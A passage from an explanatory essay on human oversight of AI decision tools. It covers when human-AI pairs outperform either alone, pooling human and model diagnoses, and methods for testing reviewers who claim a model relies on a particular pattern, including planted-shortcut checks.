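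The most useful finding for oversight in the 2024 analysis is that a person and an AI together outperformed either alone when the person was better than the AI (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). In one experiment that used the same design for several tasks, people scored 81% on photographs of birds, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

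This counts against the usual plan of having a person oversee a model that is already more accurate, but it isn't conclusive, because the analysis did not compare reviewers who had independent information with reviewers who had none. The emergency doctors were less accurate than a simple scoring rule but still knew things it did not capture.

The way people and AI combine their answers may be at fault. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this could reflect other differences between the studies. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes pooling the diagnoses of several people and several AI models. Across more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, mixed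 groups did better than groups of only people or only machines, because people and AI make different mistakes. An office could try something similar by recording the reviewer's judgement before showing them the score, then combining the two with a tested formula.

### Measuring pattern review

A pattern reviewer claims that a model responds to a particular feature, such as a slurred heartbeat or a biopsy clip. Override rates and planted scores cannot test this claim, but two other measures can.

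One test is whether people can recognise the named pattern in new cases. The organisation gives people who had no part in finding the pattern a short description of it, then shows them real cases with the scores hidden. They should agree on which cases have the pattern, and those cases should have higher scores than the rest. People would often disagree about grooming in the mug-shot study, because one reviewer's rating of one photograph was too noisy to rely on.

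The other measure is whether the pattern predicts the outcome, Y, in data that nobody used to train the model or name the pattern. If K is the set of known factors and F is the new feature, the test is whether P(Y | K, F) differs from P(Y | K) in these held-back cases. A shortcut such as a biopsy clip might well pass this test too.

The method of Guo and colleagues can add a measure of novelty by estimating how much a feature would improve the decisions experts already make. In the fake-video data, information about facial flickering could improve people's judgements more than the AI's predictions, so people were underusing this feature and might benefit from being taught to look for it. A low estimate could mean either that the feature is useless or that experts already use it. *ComplLLM* (2026) builds on this work by training language models to point out useful signals that decision-makers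 have overlooked in written records.

Developers could also test pattern reviewers with planted errors. They could train one copy of a network on images after adding a small mark to most of those from sick patients, and another copy on clean images. Reviewers would then look for patterns in both without knowing which was which. Ludwig and Mullainathan ran a simpler check of this kind when they asked people to describe faces morphed by age. If reviewers usually miss a planted mark, their failure to find a shortcut in the hospital's real model is little reassurance.
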